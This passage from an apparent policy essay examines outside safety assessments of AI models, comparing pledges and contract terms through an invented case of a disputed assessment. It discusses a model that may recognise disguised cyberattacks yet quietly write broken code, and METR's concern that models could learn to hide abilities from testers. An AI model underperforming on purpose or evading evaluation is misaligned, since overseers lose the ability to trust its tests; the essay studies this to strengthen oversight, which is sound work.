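Ireland used a milder incentive. Under its Defamation Act 2009, a court deciding whether a story was fair and reasonable could consider whether the publisher had followed the Press Council's code or an equivalent one. This gave publishers a reason to join, but those that stayed out did not have to pay the other side's legal costs when they won. A similar rule for AI would let a developer use a completed outside assessment as evidence of care if someone sued it over harm from its model.

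Lawmakers who want to penalise AI companies for staying out of a scheme would face the same difficulty as Britain's ministers. If only a few developers matter and most of them refuse to join, the penalty falls on most of the industry at once, and politicians may lose the will to apply it.

### Whether enforcement punishes only those who promise

Suppose one developer promises 20 days of outside testing and delivers ten, while its rival promises nothing and has no outside testing. Under deception law, the FTC can act only against the first developer, even though its model had more scrutiny. That developer's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

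The objection is sound as far as deception law goes, but it leaves out that the first company may have won customers from its rival by advertising testing it didn't do. Stopping such advertising protects competitors that kept their promises or made none, though it doesn't help the people at risk from the rival's untested model.

American privacy law had the same problem. Companies at first wrote privacy policies voluntarily, so a company without one had few promises to break. In 2004 a California law began requiring commercial websites that collected residents' personal information to post a policy. The FTC could then act against companies that broke these required policies. Many companies wrote vague policies that few customers read, so requiring them to publish policies did not guarantee good promises.

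SB 53 applies the same approach to large AI developers. The AI Act goes further, because companies that decline its code of practice must still meet the Act's duties. Meta declined the code but still has to satisfy the Commission about any model that poses systemic risk in Europe, and it may have to answer more questions than Google, which signed. Insurers and customers can also be harder on a company that made no promise than on one that fell short, by refusing to cover or buy a model that no outsider has tested.

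SB 53's main duties don't apply to smaller developers, and neither law requires a company to accept a particular assessor. But if both developers in the example were large enough for SB 53 to cover them fully, the rival's release report would have to disclose that no outside evaluator was involved, and customers could compare that with the first company's ten days.

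## One disputed assessment followed from start to finish

The company, the assessor and every number in the following case are invented. A developer lets an outside assessor test its new model for 30 working days, with a draft report due on day 30 and the launch planned for day 45. This testing period is generous, since Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no leading developer appeared to have given outside assessors more than 20 working days.

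The company tells customers that its model recognises and stops at least 95% of cyberattacks disguised as ordinary programming work. To check this, the assessor sends the model 200 disguised requests. The model openly refuses 110, gives working help with six, and answers the other 84 with code that doesn't run. The assessor could tell from the model's reasoning traces whether it recognised those 84 attacks and held back, or just wrote bad code.

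### Under a bare pledge and an approval right

The pledge resembles the White House accord. The contract follows the excerpts that OpenAI published, but the company's conduct in this case is not based on OpenAI's. The assessor needs the company's written approval to publish anything, and both the assessor's results and the contract's terms are secret.

On day 20 the company withdraws the reasoning traces, saying that a leak would help competitors copy the model. The assessor can protest, carry on without them or resign. It could sue if the contract listed the traces, but no court would rule before the launch. It can't tell the public what it has lost, because the terms that promised the traces are confidential.

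On day 30 the assessor has finished three of its five sets of tests. It lost time redesigning tests around the missing traces, and two more days to a fault on its own servers. The company can allow more time but refuses, and doesn't have to explain.

On day 35 the assessor sends the company a draft calling the 95% claim unsupported, because the assessor can show recognition only for the 110 attacks (55%) that the model openly refused. Some of the draft's reviewers may not be engineers, just as OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the invented case, the reviewers have no deadline.

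On day 40 the company objects to the method. It argues that 194 of the 200 requests produced no working attack, so the safeguards stopped 97% of them. This is reasonable, since broken code harms nobody. But an attacker might get working code by rewording a request that the model failed to recognise. The traces would help settle this, but the company has them. The accord sets no testing method, and the assessor can soften its wording or risk never publishing.

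On day 45 the company launches, and it can truthfully announce that an outside assessor tested the model. Its threat to leave worries only the assessor, which would lose future work. The company has little reason to leave, because the pledge hasn't delayed the launch.

The finding could still come out later. One of OpenAI's excerpts exempts academic publications based on the publicly released version, so the assessor could repeat its 200 requests on that version and publish the results. But that would take time and money, and readers still wouldn't learn about the withdrawn traces. The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, so a regulator could demand the draft if it knew the draft existed.

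The company might not use all of these rights. A company acting in good faith could approve the same draft on day 36.

### Under the full terms

Suppose the two sides had instead signed a fuller contract. Before testing, they name an arbitrator, add the assessment to a public register, and record how the assessor will count its results. In this case, an attack counts as stopped only if the model recognised it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend recording the counting method in advance, which scientists call pre-registration.

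When the company withdraws the traces on day 20, it has one day to give its reason in writing and offer a safe substitute. It offers summaries written by its own staff. The assessor rejects them and goes to the arbitrator, who has 15 working days to rule.

Meanwhile the company must preserve the withheld traces under seal. This needs an explicit rule because deleting test data is often good practice. OpenAI offers assessors "zero-data retention" where they need it, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to keep test material only with the auditor's consent. Without the rule, the company could delete the traces before the arbitrator orders it to hand them over. By day 24 the company must also publish a notice that it has withdrawn the traces, with a signed comment from the assessor.

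On day 30 the assessor gets one extension of five working days, and the launch moves to day 50. Both sides publish their reasons. The assessor can blame the missing traces but must also admit the fault on its servers. It then finishes the remaining tests.

The draft and the arbitrator's ruling both arrive on day 35. The arbitrator accepts that a leak would be damaging but finds the staff summaries inadequate, and orders the company to let the assessor read the traces under supervision. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries do this, with document rooms on the company's premises, escorts for visitors and accounts that expire automatically.

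In its draft, the assessor calls the 95% claim unsupported. It also says it has reached no conclusion about whether the model hid abilities from its testers, because it hasn't been able to check the traces.

The company objects to the method on day 40, halfway through its ten-day comment period. The arbitrator can't hear this objection because she rules only on access and redactions. The assessor keeps the counting rule it recorded before testing and agrees to print the company's 97% beside its own figure.

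A different objection might have justified a change. OpenAI notes in its playbook for evaluators that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. If the assessor had tested a coding agent only with single questions, the company could fairly have asked for more realistic tests, and the assessor would have logged its response to the request.

While it waits for the remaining comments, the assessor reads the 84 traces. The model had recognised the attack in 24 of them and had simply written bad code in the other 60. That brings the number of recognised attacks to 134, or 67%. The assessor can now report that its tests contradict the 95% claim.

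On day 45, the last day for comments, the company asks the assessor to remove the wording of the disguised requests and the 67% figure from the report. The assessor agrees to cut the wording, which attackers could copy, but sends the dispute over the figure, which the company calls a trade secret, to the arbitrator. The company also announces that it is leaving and wants to launch that day. It is free to leave, but that only releases it from future assessments. Its duties for this model last another 90 days and include waiting until day 50 to launch.

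By day 49 the company has to announce that it has left and that it still disputes a finding. The report comes out on day 50 without the 67% figure. As METR did in its report on four companies, the assessor tells readers whether anything removed was important to its conclusions, and it says this figure was. On day 60 the arbitrator rules that the figure isn't a trade secret, and the assessor restores it.

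The ruling on access took fifteen working days, which was too long because it used up half the planned testing time. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is worth less to evaluators who have no time to use it. The assessor had time to read 84 traces, but not the thousands it would have needed to look for hidden abilities, so the final report keeps the disclaimer about them. A temporary order within three days would have restored access on day 23.

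| Day and event | Bare pledge: who can do what | Bare pledge: what the public learns | Full terms: who can do what | Full terms: what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20: company withdraws traces | Assessor can protest or resign | Nothing | Assessor can seek a ruling; company must keep the traces | By day 24, that the company withdrew them |
| 30: tests unfinished | Company can refuse more time | Nothing | Assessor gets five more days | Both sides' reasons and the new launch date |
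| 35: draft calls the claim unsupported | Company can block publication | Nothing | Company has ten days to comment; assessor can read the traces under supervision | The ruling on access |
| 40: company objects to the method | Assessor can soften the draft or risk a block | Nothing | Assessor keeps or changes its method and records why | Nothing new |
| 45: company wants to launch and leave | Company can launch | That an outsider tested the model | Company can leave but can't launch yet | By day 49, that it left and disputes a finding |
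| 50: new launch date | Assessor can retest the public model | Perhaps the results of a retest, later | Company can launch; assessor can publish | The report, without one figure |
| 60: ruling on the redaction | Nobody has a ruling to enforce | Nothing more | Assessor can restore the figure | The 67% figure |

### The clauses in plain wording

Days are working days unless the clause specifies otherwise.

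1. **Register.** When testing starts, both sides publish their names, the subject of the assessment and the dates for the draft and the final report. Either side can update the entry without the other's permission.
2. **Test plan.** Before testing, the assessor records what it will test and how it will count the results. It can change the plan later if it records why.
3. **Access.** The company provides everything on the attached list. If it withdraws an item, it gives a written reason within one day, offers the closest safe substitute and keeps whatever it is withholding.
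4. **Missing evidence.** If the assessor lacks evidence it needs, it names the question it can't answer and explains why.
5. **Extension.** If the draft isn't ready on day 30, the assessor gets five more days, once. Both sides publish signed reasons. The final report and the launch move back by five days.
6. **Comments.** The company has ten days to comment on the draft. The assessor answers each comment in a log and decides the final text. It publishes the report, the log and the company's reply within five more days. The company waits until then to launch. If the assessor misses that date, the company may launch but must describe the assessment as incomplete.
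7. **Redactions.** The company may remove the kinds of secret on the attached list, but not the assessor's conclusions. The assessor tells readers whether anything removed was important to a conclusion.
8. **Rulings.** Either side can send a dispute about access or redactions to the named arbitrator, who rules within 15 days. Both sides obey the ruling, and the arbitrator publishes the result.
9. **Notice.** The company has four business days to announce that it has withdrawn access, that a serious disagreement remains after the comment period, or that the work has ended early. The assessor adds a signed statement of whether it agrees. If the company announces nothing, the assessor publishes the notice.
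10. **Leaving.** Either side can leave at any time. For 90 calendar days afterwards, the company still keeps its records, obeys rulings and observes the launch date for this model, and the assessor may still publish its findings.

Clause 4 requires the assessor to name the unanswered question, because a customer learns very little from "our access was limited". The PCAOB's standard allows a disclaimer when evidence once existed but the client's record-retention policy has made it unavailable. A company that deleted the sealed traces would therefore still get a disclaimer.

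Clause 9 should also include the SEC's rule for weekend events, which starts the four business days on the next business day. A company that left on a Saturday would have until Thursday, the same deadline as if it had left on Friday.

Companies may be reluctant to publish a full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could instead publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and give the full report to its board. Clause 6 could allow this if the summary included every conclusion and disclaimer.

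### What the full terms fail to prevent

A company may refuse to sign the full terms, and has good reason to if it expects a bad result. The invented developer launches on day 45 with its 95% claim intact under the bare pledge, but under the full terms it launches a week later and everyone can read that the real figure is 67%. The leaders of AMD and Palantir, among others, did not sign even the White House accord, which has none of these clauses, according to Hindustan Times. Assessors also see advantages in lighter terms. METR called its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol an excellent step forward, and supported trying out methods without the extra friction of formal oversight.

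A company that signs can still keep its weakest safeguard out of the test plan. The public register would help a little, since customers could see that an assessment covered biological risk but not hacking.

The company can also break the contract and launch on day 45. If the assessor went to an arbitrator that day, the arbitrator would have until day 60 to rule, and customers could use the model for those 15 days. The assessor could publish its findings immediately and claim for breach of contract, but neither step would take the model off the market.

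A contract also can't guarantee that the tests will reveal how the model really behaves. If later models misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems. The invented assessor might therefore have had to say that it couldn't reach a conclusion about hidden abilities, even if it had kept the traces throughout.

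The hardest failure to spot is an assessor softening its own draft. The log records changes only after the company sees the draft on day 35. If the assessor changes "unsupported" to "not yet fully demonstrated" on day 34 because it hopes to test the next model, there is no company comment or disagreement to report. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results, but an assessor could still soften its findings in the hope of future work.

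Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. They also note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI assessor would struggle to stay below that level with so few leading developers to work for. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay assessors instead. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence of how well they work.
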